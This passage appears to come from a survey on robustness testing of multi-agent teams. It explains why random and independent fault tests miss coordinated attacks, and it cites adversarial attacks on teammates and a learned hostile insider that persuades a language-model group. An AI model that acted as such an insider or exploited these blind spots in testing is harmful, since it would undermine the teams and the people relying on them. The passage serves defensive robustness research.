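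Random tests provide even less evidence about deliberate attacks. If a team never fails in 1,000 episodes with random faults, one can be 95% confident that such faults cause failure in less than about 0.3% of episodes. In Phan and colleagues' predator-prey game, an agent has five possible actions at each of 50 steps, which allows about 9 × 10^34 sequences. Random tests would almost certainly miss a rare sequence that makes the team fail, but an adversary that found it could use it in every episode.

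Tests that combine several faults have a similar limit if they draw each fault independently. *MA-Mesh* (2026) does this for language-model teams by combining crashes, garbled instructions and corrupted messages. Independent draws rarely produce the combinations that coordinated attackers would choose.

Results that researchers describe as worst cases can come from a limited search. Phan and colleagues' worst-case score is the lowest among 40 fixed test groups, whose adversaries had trained against other teams. Li, Mao and colleagues report the worst of 50 randomly drawn settings for physical conditions such as mass.

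Later attacks have often done more damage than earlier ones. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that teams trained against attacks on one agent at a time remained vulnerable to an attack that also disrupts the teammates who come to help. Most earlier tests of hostile insiders among language models used scripted or prompted insiders, whereas the insider in *Persuasion from Within* (2026) learns from a model of the group it attacks.

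Only a proof can cover behaviour that nobody has tested. Regret bounds provide this guarantee for a single agent, and the filters' guarantees provide it for a group. The filters' guarantees hold for every message a Byzantine agent might send, but only if at most B agents are Byzantine and the network has enough links. They cover only the numbers that agents exchange, and the filters cannot correct a mistake that the honest agents share.
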